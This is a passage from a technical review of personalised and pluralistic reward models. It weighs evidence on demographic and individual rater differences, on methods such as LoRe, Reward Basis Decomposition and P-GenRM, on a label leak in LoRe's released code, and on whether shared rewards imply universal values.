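The smallest groups are "Other", with 7 raters, Indigenous, with 10, and Multiracial, with 11. Homan and colleagues call it striking that less-educated Indigenous raters were 3.1 times as likely as White raters to report a problem, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 16, and the estimate depends on the answers of a few people in a group of ten. A firmer finding is that Indigenous raters' chance of rating a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. The interval for the difference between these increases excludes zero, but the finding still comes from ten people, with American Indian, Native Hawaiian and other peoples grouped under one label.

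"Other" is an even weaker group. It consists of four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who preferred not to state their race and one who chose "other". Its members share only that they didn't fit elsewhere, so there is no reason to shrink one member's estimate towards the average of the rest.

The models can also miss group differences that depend on the subject. In one conversation, a user mentioned looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Seventy percent of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Yet the additive model's overall effect for Black raters is 1.14, with an interval that includes 1. An overall offset can't represent a group that is stricter about only one subject. Representing that difference would require a group component on the features of the conversation.

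### Do labels help to predict individuals?

A difference between group averages may be a poor guide to any particular member, and assuming otherwise is known as the ecological fallacy. Agreement within a group is one indication of how similar its members are. *GRASP* (2023) reports how much raters of the same region and age agree with one another and with everyone else. For one of two regions, they agreed only slightly more with one another than with outsiders. For the other, members of all three age bands agreed less with one another (about 0.06) than with outsiders (about 0.10). Values could vary more within those groups than the labels suggest, but careless answers by members would produce the same pattern, because they affect both sides of a comparison between two members and only one side of a comparison with an outsider.

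In PRISM, demographic traits also explain little of the variation in how people use rating scales. In *PEBS*, Raj fitted a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 raters, then tested whether six traits, including age, gender, region and education, explained the differences. After a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test when there are many, only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant. It explained 1.8% of the variance. For two groups of equal size, this would be a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 3 points on the 100-point scale.

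The other traits probably have small effects too. With so many raters, a trait with two categories would be significant after correction for twelve tests if it explained about 0.6% of the variance. But Raj tested the traits one at a time, so combinations of them could matter more. The tests also cover only how raters use the scale, so they can't show whether these traits affect which response raters prefer.

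Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether modelling raters' groups improves predictions of their individual judgements. They used 111,780 ratings of whether online comments were toxic, from 5,002 people in the US. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each rater. They then grouped raters by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and inserted a layer for each group between the language model and the raters' own layers. An extra layer could improve predictions just by making the network larger, so as a control they shuffled raters among the groups while keeping the groups' relative sizes.

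The table shows results for gender. The score is macro-F1, which balances performance on toxic and non-toxic comments and has a maximum of 100.

| Raters | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The differences were not statistically significant for any of the four traits. The non-binary scores varied by 6 to 7 points between runs, as expected with 23 raters.

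This result applies to raters whose past judgements the model was trained on, about 17 each on average. It doesn't test partial pooling, because nothing in the network pulls a rater's layer towards their group's average. Orlikowski and colleagues note that group traits can help as a starting point. They would expect larger benefits if the comments were about the groups being modelled, or if the groups combined several traits.

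In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested a model on people it had never seen. They trained Llama 3, Meta's language model, to predict 2,614 raters' judgements on five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations (using DICES-350). The model had the same kind of output layer as a reward model. Different versions received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, both, or neither as part of the input.

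For new texts judged by known raters, demographics improved predictions somewhat and the rater's ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new raters, neither demographics nor the ID improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. The new raters' IDs couldn't have helped because they weren't in the training data, but demographics could have if the model had learned how groups judge texts.

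The gains from demographics came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the description identified them individually. Unique combinations can easily arise. If 250 raters were assigned at random to 300 equally likely combinations, about 44% of them would share theirs with no one. A developer who tests a group-conditioned reward model only on known raters could therefore mistake memorisation of individuals for a group component. Testing on raters excluded from training, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, avoids this.

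These results are compatible with the group differences in the safety ratings. In the lynching conversation, 61% of women and 55% of men chose "unsafe", so "unsafe" is the best guess for both, and knowing a rater's gender doesn't improve accuracy. Knowing a rater's race does. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 Black and White raters is right for 25 of them, while a separate guess for each race is right for 32. Labels seem most useful for subjects that bear on the groups themselves, and averaging a test over many subjects can make that benefit disappear.

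### Groups learned from choices

Instead of using the survey, a developer can group raters by their choices, which can reveal divisions that no survey covered. But clustering methods return groups even when none exist. Suppose raters' weights on warnings follow a single normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Splitting the raters at the mean gives two clusters with average weights of 0.88 and −0.08, and the difference between them accounts for 64% of the variance. In the invented example, two real groups with a slightly misplaced boundary had these same averages. A learned boundary can therefore move personal differences into the group component, the reverse of the error caused by a misplaced demographic boundary.

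Choosing the number of clusters by held-out accuracy doesn't show whether the clusters are real, and the same is true of PAL's prototypes. The number can also depend on the model's assumptions about people's errors, as it did for Li and colleagues' sweet potato rankings.

Stability is a useful further check:

1. Split each rater's choices at random into two halves.
2. Cluster the raters separately on each half.
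3. Count how often two raters who are together in one clustering are also together in the other, and compare this with the rate expected by chance.

Stable clusters show that raters have lasting differences, but the raters may not form distinct groups, because a continuum split at the same point twice would also produce fairly stable clusters. A developer should also compare the clusters' predictions with those from random groups of the same size, as in the toxicity study.

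A small test shows why these checks matter. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) learned a 16-number embedding for each of 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They then divided the people into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. On held-out comparisons, a pooled model was 52.1% accurate, and the two cluster models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate.

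Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the clustered models align better with each group. They report gains of 1.1 and 0.6 percentage points without margins of error, and all three models are close to the 50% expected from guessing. They don't break down the pooled model's accuracy by cluster, so it may already have reached 53% on the first cluster. They also didn't compare the results with random clusters. In the method's favour, each cluster's model had less data than the pooled model, which would normally lower its accuracy.

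The embeddings give little evidence of groups, although the raters may well differ. In a version with eight numbers per person, Shashidhar and colleagues point out seven pairs of raters with similarities above 0.7 or below −0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the 21 raters form 210 pairs, and random embeddings of that length would produce about seven or eight such pairs. With 16 numbers per person, they point out different pairs, and the strongest similarity is 0.45, which random embeddings would often exceed.

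### Why keep demographic labels?

Labels that predict individuals poorly can still be useful. Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic attributes are most defensible when used to define and audit a reference population, rather than to assume that a group has one viewpoint. For example, a developer can audit a reward model by calculating its accuracy separately for older and younger raters, even if the model doesn't use age. Each result is an average over a group, so the members needn't be alike, and the audit can reveal that the model works poorly for some people even if nobody knows why.

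Labels also let a developer correct an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 69% of a country's raters are men, who give warnings an average weight of 0.2, and the rest are women, who give them an average weight of 0.8. The average over raters is 0.39. If the population is half women, reweighting the raters to match gives 0.50. Learned clusters don't allow this correction by themselves, because no census records how many people belong to each cluster.

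The correction gets harder with several traits, because public statistics often give only the share of people with each trait, not each combination. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies these shares to estimate the size of each combination, which assumes that the traits are independent. If half of a country's people are women and 20% have a degree, the method puts women with degrees at 10% of the population, even if the true figure is 13%.

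One method predicts how a country's people will answer a survey question. A language model writes several different perspectives for each demographic group, instead of one supposedly typical view, and predicts answers from each. The predicted distributions were 8% to 26% closer to real survey results than those of Modular Pluralism, a method that gives each broad community a single distribution. This supports modeling differences within demographic groups as well as between them, but the perspectives are simulated and may not resemble those of real members. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by population. Population weights should have worked best if the predictions for each group and the estimated group sizes had been accurate.

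Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from a broad range of backgrounds and recording their demographics. If money is short, they would have each rater judge fewer conversations so that each conversation has more raters. This helps with estimating group averages. With 1,000 comparisons from a group whose members' weights have a variance of 0.34, the typical error in the group's estimated average weight would be about 0.19 if ten raters made 100 comparisons each, and about 0.09 if a hundred raters made ten each. However, estimates of the personal component would be less accurate, because each rater's estimate would depend on ten comparisons instead of a hundred.

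## Do rater-specific terms improve prediction on real preference data?

Demographic labels rarely help predict how an individual rater will choose, so predicting those choices depends heavily on the rater-specific terms. Researchers first tested these terms mostly on disagreements they had constructed. More recent studies use real raters' choices, and their results conflict. Three report that rater-specific terms raise held-out pairwise accuracy on PRISM by about 2 to 9 percentage points. A fourth, which measured the effect of those terms separately, found no gain.

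### LoRe's reported gains

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a few reward functions that all raters share and gives each rater a weight on every function. As in PAL, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and for a new rater, the developer fits only the weights.

Bose and colleagues fitted each rater's weights to about four comparisons from PRISM. LoRe then correctly predicted 71.0% of held-out comparisons, against 62.5% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) later ran LoRe as a baseline for their own method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table gives both teams' accuracy, averaged over known and new raters. The raters in PersonalLLM are simulated and score responses by a mix of ten existing reward models, while those in TL;DR are 40 people who compared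 summaries of Reddit posts.

| Data | Pooled, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Pooled, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse raters | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per known rater | 60.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per known rater | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

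LoRe's advantage shrank on TL;DR and disappeared on the other two datasets. Bose and colleagues trained one layer on top of a frozen reward model, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a much smaller language model. This difference could explain the result on PersonalLLM, where Lee and colleagues' pooled model was stronger. It doesn't explain the result on PRISM, where the two teams' pooled models were only 2.4 points apart but LoRe's accuracy fell by 11 points.

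### A formatting error in the released code

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason for the drop on PRISM in the code released with LoRe. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list, so the rejected text reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone, including on held-out data, which had the same flaw.

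When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, held-out accuracy was about 98%. After they formatted both responses the same way, it fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model without further training. They also found and fixed an error in which the code took the wrong part of the network as its reference reward.

Bose and colleagues published 71.0%, not 98%, and the error doesn't fully explain their result. The punctuation revealed the answer for every rater, so a pooled model trained on the same data should have used it too, yet the published pooled figure is 62.5%. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence in which the LoRe team attributed the discrepancy in accuracy to the preprocessing. At the least, the 8.5-point gain on PRISM is not reliable evidence of personal preferences.

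### Separating the population term from the personal term

Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues' own method, keeps LoRe's shared reward directions but splits each rater's weights in two:

reward for rater u = e · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e is the response's embedding, V holds the shared reward directions, w̄ contains the population's weights, and δ_u is the rater's departure from them. In the notation of the mixed-effects model, Vw̄ corresponds to β and Vδ_u to c_u. There is no group component. The weights can be negative, so a rater can dislike what others like even if the model has only one direction.

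The loss includes a separate ridge penalty for each part:

λ_pop × (length of Vw̄)² + λ_δ × average over raters of (length of Vδ_u)²

The penalties keep the average of the personal terms close to zero, though nothing requires it to be exactly zero. For any given set of rater rewards, the total penalty is lowest when the population term equals λ_δ/(λ_δ + λ_pop) times the raters' average reward. Eldagla and colleagues set λ_δ to 10 and λ_pop to 0.01 after tuning, which makes this fraction 99.9%.

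To measure what the personal terms add, the researchers fit the whole model, then set every δ_u to zero and tested it again. This isolates the effect of the personal terms better than comparing two separately trained models, because the data, embeddings and shared directions stay the same.

### The result on Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues used 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. Picking one response out of four gives three pairs, so the median rater made about 75 choices. They took the embeddings from Skywork, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they left unchanged.

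Skywork alone correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points more, and LoRe 3.2 points fewer. The personal terms contributed −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so all of the improvement came from the population term, which had adapted to these 200 raters as a whole.

LoRe's poor result is little evidence for or against its constraint on the weights. It fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but correctly predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, a sign of severe overfitting. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without its penalty, which they consider its most favourable setting, and they attribute the gap between the methods to regularization.

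Too strong a penalty could have hidden real personal differences, so Eldagla and colleagues varied the penalty λ_δ from 0 to 16. The contribution of the personal terms stayed within noise throughout. With no penalty it was −0.0012 ± 0.0024, although they also stopped training once validation results levelled off, which can itself keep personal terms small. The 37 raters with at least 250 pairs showed no gain either.

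They then tested new raters. They fitted the shared parts to 140 raters and learned only δ_u for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from the new rater | Population term only | With the rater's own term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

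Adapting to a new rater never improved prediction over the population term. It did worse with five and ten pairs, probably because the estimates were shrunk too little. The method's loss function averages over pairs, so if Eldagla and colleagues kept that form for new raters, the penalty shrank an estimate from five pairs no more than one from fifty, whereas the shrinkage formula would shrink the five-pair estimate much more. Better shrinkage could have kept adaptation from doing worse, but the results with 25 and 50 pairs don't suggest that it would have improved on the population term.

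### Could the method have found personal differences?

A null result can mean that raters hardly differ or that the method can't detect how they differ. Eldagla and colleagues checked the second possibility by introducing known differences between raters.

The first check used 60 simulated raters who each liked some qualities of a response and disliked others. All of them judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, so a single reward direction could not succeed by recognising which rater a response was written for. At least two raters made opposite choices on 37% of the pairs. On one split of the data, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices correctly, while the raters' own directions predicted 91%. Over four runs, a rater's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than that of another rater chosen at random. On the real preference data in PRISM and Community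 Alignment, this difference was about zero.

In the second check, Eldagla and colleagues used the embeddings of real PRISM responses. They chose a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it and added an artificial one, with opposite signs for two groups of raters. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it.

These checks show that the method works when differences are large and simple. The added signal was half as long as the typical difference between the embeddings of two real responses. If such differences were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, the component along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the total length, so the signal was about 32 times as large as that component. Real embeddings aren't spread so evenly, but real personal preferences could still be much fainter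 than the added signal. The simulated raters were also perfectly consistent, and the researchers left out pairs on which a rater was nearly indifferent.

In both checks, the differences were already directions in Skywork's embedding, so the checks test the fitting but not the embedding. Skywork was trained to give each response a single score, and that training may have discarded qualities on which people disagree. If so, fitting on top of the embedding could not recover them.

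### How far the null result reaches

The result doesn't test differences between countries, because the model has no group component. A country difference can be too small to detect in one person's choices but still easy to estimate from many people's. If the variance between countries is 0.04, and the sampling variance of a weight estimated from n comparisons is 4/n (the earlier approximation), then 16 comparisons from one rater give a shrinkage weight of 0.14. With 1,600 comparisons from a hundred raters in the same country, it is 0.94. Restricting the data to English probably also removed most of the French, Italian and Brazilian raters.

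On PRISM, the median rater had 15 held-out pairs, too few to judge whether the personal term helped a particular person, since the standard error would be about 12 percentage points. Having few pairs per rater is less of a problem for the average, because the test had 15,754 pairs in all. The more serious limit is that each rater also supplied little data for fitting.

Pairwise accuracy can also miss real differences. For example, *PEBS* reduced the loss but left accuracy unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues judge the personal terms by accuracy, so they could have missed differences between raters who agree on which response is better but not on how strongly they prefer it.

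They rightly limit their conclusion to what the method can recover with this embedding, type of model and amount of data, and they say it doesn't show that individual preferences are absent. Still, the result gives developers with a similar set-up good reason to expect little from personal weights.

### What the population term contains

The population term is easier to use for prediction than to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted the model to each. The two population directions had a cosine of only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical directions. Yet the first half's direction predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own direction did (67.0% versus 67.2%). Very different weights on the embedding can give nearly the same ranking of responses.

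They also compared the population direction with eleven named concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed in that quality, and they used the average difference between the embeddings as the concept's direction. Seven concepts matched the population direction better than chance, but "values" and "safety" did not. The closest match was "confidence", with a cosine of 0.077, which accounts for only 0.6% of the population direction's squared length.

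The matches also depend on which language model wrote the examples. When a second model followed the same instructions to write examples for six of the concepts, the average cosine between the two versions was 0.67. For "repetition" it was −0.25, so the two versions pointed in partly opposite directions. It is therefore risky to use such matches to name what raters have in common.

Predictions carried over poorly between datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM correctly predicted raters' choices on 59.8% of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 63.6% for Skywork alone and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment. The two datasets differ in their raters, prompts, responses and rating methods, so this test can't isolate the effect of the raters. The 70.5% comes from a separate fit and is well above the 67.0% in the main experiment, which suggests that results vary more between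 experiments than between repeated runs of the same experiment.

### Variational reward factorization

Lee and colleagues' own method, variational reward factorization, did better than pooling. Like LoRe, it combines a few shared reward functions, but it describes each rater by a normal distribution instead of a single set of weights. A network converts each of the rater's past comparisons into a mean and a variance, then averages the means, giving more weight to those with a low variance. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and another gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the combined distribution has a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.33. The rater's weight on each reward function depends on how close this distribution is to the one the model learned for that function.

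The method also makes less confident predictions when the reward functions disagree. It shrinks the rater's average reward gap using almost the same formula as the earlier approximation for pooled gaps, but with 0.39 in place of 0.35 and the variance taken over reward functions instead of groups. If a rater gives equal weight to two functions with gaps of 3 and −1, the average is 1 and the variance is 4, so the predicted probability is 65% instead of the 73% that a gap of 1 usually gives.

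On PRISM, the method's accuracy was 61.8%, against 60.1% for the pooled model. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per known rater, it was 62.9% against 60.9%. Lee and colleagues trained the pooled model on the same raters and retrained the same language model for it, which is a fairer comparison than many. But several of their results suggest that the gain may not come from knowing the rater:

- With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss in place of the special one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model. Rater-specific weights alone were therefore not enough to beat pooling.
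- The lead over PAL, the closest rival on PRISM, was largest when the model had seen a single comparison from the rater. One comparison reveals very little about a person, so the lead may come from better shared functions or from PAL's overfitting.
- The pooled model's average loss on PRISM was 0.686. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.693, and giving every predicted winner a 60% chance would give about 0.673. The pooled model was badly overconfident, so better tuning might have improved it.

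Lee and colleagues don't report a test with another rater's weights. The most useful missing comparison would keep the reward functions and the special loss but give every rater the average weights. If accuracy stayed near 61.8%, the gain would come from the shared part.

### P-GenRM

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) personalises the reward by writing scoring criteria for each rater. The model reads three of the rater's past choices, describes what the rater seems to like, then writes weighted criteria for the prompt and scores each response against them. When one user asked for music, for example, it gave helpfulness 30 points out of 100 and factual accuracy 20. It can also average the scores from several sets of criteria and include scores based on similar users' past choices.

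The tests covered 720 PRISM raters and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. An earlier team had filtered both datasets for users whose choices seemed suited to personalisation, so the gains may be smaller for ordinary raters. The table shows results for the versions with 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 63.3% | 67.2% |
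| Variational preference learning | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 sets of criteria and 8 similar users | 68.1% | 75.9% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 57.7% | 66.9% |

The pooled model beat both older personalised models by at least 5 points. Comparing P-GenRM only with other personalised models would therefore have greatly exaggerated the benefit of personalisation.

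P-GenRM beats the pooled model on PRISM by 2 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. Personalization may not explain the whole lead, because P-GenRM also generates written reasoning before it scores, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained it in three stages, while the pooled model outputs a number directly. Training a version of P-GenRM in the same way but without the rater's past choices would separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the rater's history.

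Past choices can also teach a model what raters in general like. An untrained Llama model was right 52.6% of the time on PRISM when it reasoned without a history, and 56.2% with the rater's past choices in its prompt. Another rater's choices might have helped as much. What raters write about themselves can also teach a model these general preferences. In a smaller test, including the rater's own instructions for AI systems raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 62.4% to 64.2%. The example instructions that Zhang, Lin and colleagues give ask the AI to be kind, respectful and truthful, which most raters would probably want.

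Among the positive studies, the last row of the table comes closest to a test with another rater's parameters. P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM fell by 7.7 points when it used only similar users' choices, which is evidence that the model uses the rater's own history. But the drop doesn't measure the benefit of that history, because a model trained to follow a history does badly when given the wrong one. With the substitute history, P-GenRM did 5.6 points worse than the pooled model. The benefit is at most 2 points, which is how much P-GenRM with the rater's own history beat the pooled model by before the extra sampling.

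Accuracy on Chatbot Arena also changes in a puzzling way with the amount of history. It was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The third choice added more than the second and the fourth added nothing, whereas learning about a person should bring gradually smaller gains. The standard errors are about 2 points, so some of the jump at the third choice may be noise.

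### Controls for a convincing test

Reward Basis Decomposition had the best controls but a narrow set-up, and the positive studies had more flexible models but weaker controls. A study that combined the strengths of both would need to do the following:

1. Compare the full model with its own shared part, and with a pooled model that has the same language model, loss, reasoning and tuning.
2. Predict each rater's held-out choices with another rater's parameters. The other rater should come first from the whole sample and then from the same country or cluster. If parameters from the same country work as well as the rater's own, the gain belongs in a group component. The rater's own parameters must also beat the shared model, for the reason P-GenRM's results illustrate.
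3. Shuffle the judgements among raters and refit the model, much as the toxicity study shuffled raters among groups, to see whether any gain remains.
4. Plant differences of several sizes in the text of the responses, before the language model reads them, and make the simulated raters answer inconsistently at a realistic rate. The smallest difference that the method recovers shows what a null result can exclude.
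5. Hold out whole conversations, and hold out whole raters for any claim about new people. Report the loss as well as accuracy, with margins of error that reflect the choice of raters and not only repeated training runs.
6. Ask some raters the same questions twice. If they repeat their choice 80% of the time, no model can predict more than about 89% of their choices. A result of 98% would then point to an error in the data, such as stray brackets around the rejected response.

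## Does a large shared component show that values are universal?

For 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, a reward shared by all raters predicted choices as well as one with a term for each rater. A developer who takes such a result as evidence that values are universal might mean that people in all cultures hold the same values, or that some values are right for everyone, whatever people think. Preference data can support the first claim, under conditions that few datasets meet, but they can't establish the second.

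### Agreement, relativism and realism

Whether cultures agree about morality is a question of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines "descriptive moral relativism" as the view that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that their disagreements matter much more than their agreements. Surveys and preference data can provide evidence for or against this view.

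Metaethical relativism, or relativism for short, is a view about what makes moral judgements true. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) defines it as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. A relativist might hold that "polygamy is wrong" is true relative to one society's moral code and false relative to another's. Moral realists hold that some moral truths don't depend on what any person or society thinks.

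Neither realism nor relativism follows from the facts about agreement. If every culture condemned theft, a relativist could say that their codes happen to match, and if cultures disagreed about theft, a realist could say that some of them are mistaken. Realists also don't have to claim that every moral question has an objective answer. Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, describes realism as the claim that some moral truths are objective, not necessarily all.

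### The argument in six steps

The argument from a large shared component to universal values goes as follows:

1. The responses that raters compared differed on the values in question.
2. The raters represented their cultures.
3. The prompts and responses meant the same thing in every language.
4. The group components are small because the groups differ little, not because the model shrank them or had too little data.
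5. Therefore, these cultures agree on the values in question.
6. Therefore, these values are right for everyone.

### Responses that differ on the values

A reward model can learn a feature's weight only from comparisons between responses that differ on that feature. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss, where some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one. Suppose one group has a weight of +1 on religious content and another has −1, but both responses are secular and one is clearer. Both groups pick the clearer response, so clarity gets a large shared weight. The comparison contains no information about how either group values religious content, so the penalty on departures from the shared weights keeps the group-specific weights for it at zero.

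The survey of 15,000 people that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside Community Alignment suggests that this is a common problem. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each. Three responses covered the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, and the fourth was Llama 3.3's default answer. Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

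In every country, participants varied widely on both dimensions. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends, in a region that contained only 41% of participants' scores.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each participant saw about seven per dimension. The main analysis excluded choices of the default answer, which US participants picked 61% of the time, so their scores are based on about three choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores are less noisy because they are averages over many more prompts.

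A simpler count avoids this problem. When a model independently wrote four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time. At the 15% rate, a rater who made 19 judgements, the median in PRISM, would see a traditional answer in about three of them. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably make the values in their answers more varied.

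Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. They asked one model to write four responses representing diverse values, all at once. The share of sets of four with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

They then tested whether more varied responses make values easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the response that best fitted a given value. They trained Llama 3.3 on these choices by direct preference optimization, which uses comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

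| Value | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Asking one model for varied responses made a large difference, while using 21 models instead of one made little. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and also scored the results, so the experiment shows what can be learned from the responses, not what people would choose. Varied responses could also exaggerate disagreement, because a rater may reject a caricature of someone else's values more firmly than the milder answers a chatbot would normally give.

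Even when the responses are varied, agreement about everyday subjects such as travel tips is poor evidence of agreement about subjects the prompts don't raise, such as abortion. In the survey, the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, although they explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political, while the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. They also excluded politics and human rights when they generated the preset prompts for Community Alignment.

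Leaving default answers out of the survey analysis may also have made India and the US look more alike. Indian participants picked the default answer 35% of the time, compared with 61% for US participants, and default answers mostly leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values.

### Raters who represent their cultures

Online raters from different countries, like the Moral Machine's visitors, may resemble one another more than they resemble other people in their own countries. Suppose a fifth of the people in each of two countries speak English and do online work, and they give religious content a weight of 0. Everyone else gives it +1 in the first country and −1 in the second. The countries' true averages are +0.8 and −0.8, but a dataset of online workers would show no difference between them. Matching the sample to the census on age and gender wouldn't help if online workers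 of every age and gender gave religious content a weight of 0.

It is unclear how similar real raters are. Community Alignment's raters all needed some English. The survey is better evidence, because most participants read everything in their own language and the samples matched national figures on education and region as well as age and gender. The countries still looked similar, so the English requirement can't fully explain the similarity. However, the Moral Machine found marked differences between countries even among visitors to a single website.

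Countries are also imperfect substitutes for cultures. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language, values and practices as interchangeable proxies for culture. If two religious communities disagree but make up the same share of every country, the country components will be zero and the disagreement will appear in the personal components.

### The same meaning in every language

Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group, so people with the same values answer alike whatever their language. Without it, a reward model can show group differences that don't exist or miss ones that do. Suppose English-speaking and Hindi-speaking raters both have a weight of 0.4 on warnings, but the network that computes the features registers Hindi warnings at half strength. To fit the Hindi speakers' choices, the model has to estimate their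 weight as 0.8. If their true weight were 0.2, the model would estimate 0.4, the same as for English speakers, and miss the real difference.

Translation can cause similar errors when it changes how only one response comes across, for example by making it sound rude. A stiff translation that lowers both rewards equally doesn't affect the comparison. In the survey, professional translators worked from the same English text, and the researchers dropped a few prompts that didn't transfer, such as one about the SAT.

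If a language model writes new responses in each language, raters may not be comparing the same options. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. The English version emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi version emphasised saving time and removing economic barriers.

Even with a perfect translation, people can use the same word for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism gives the example of courage, which warriors and pacifists may both value while admiring different acts. A feature for praising courage could therefore have a large shared weight even if a feature for praising combat has large group-specific components. The size of the shared component depends partly on how abstract the features are.

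Researchers can also create apparent agreement when they translate. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can translate another society's language only by assuming that its members agree with us on most matters. If they seem to have many strange beliefs about trees, we have probably mistranslated their word for "tree". But a researcher who treats every surprising answer as a translation error will discard some real disagreements too, so a check on the translation should not depend on whether the answers look familiar.

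### Small differences or strong shrinkage?

Shrinkage makes groups with little data look more alike than they are. In the earlier example with a between-group variance τ² of 0.25 and four comparisons per group, the shrunk estimates have a variance of only 0.05, so a typical departure appears to be 0.22 when it is really 0.5. Researchers should therefore use the estimate of τ² and its margin of error, not the spread of the shrunk estimates, to judge how much groups differ.

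To show agreement, the whole interval for τ² has to lie below a value the researcher considers small, not just include zero. Suppose that value is 0.04, which puts most groups within 0.4 of the average. With five countries, the observed variance would have to be below about 0.005, even if the researcher knew each country's weight exactly. With 30 countries, it could be as high as 0.022.

### Do large group components support relativism?

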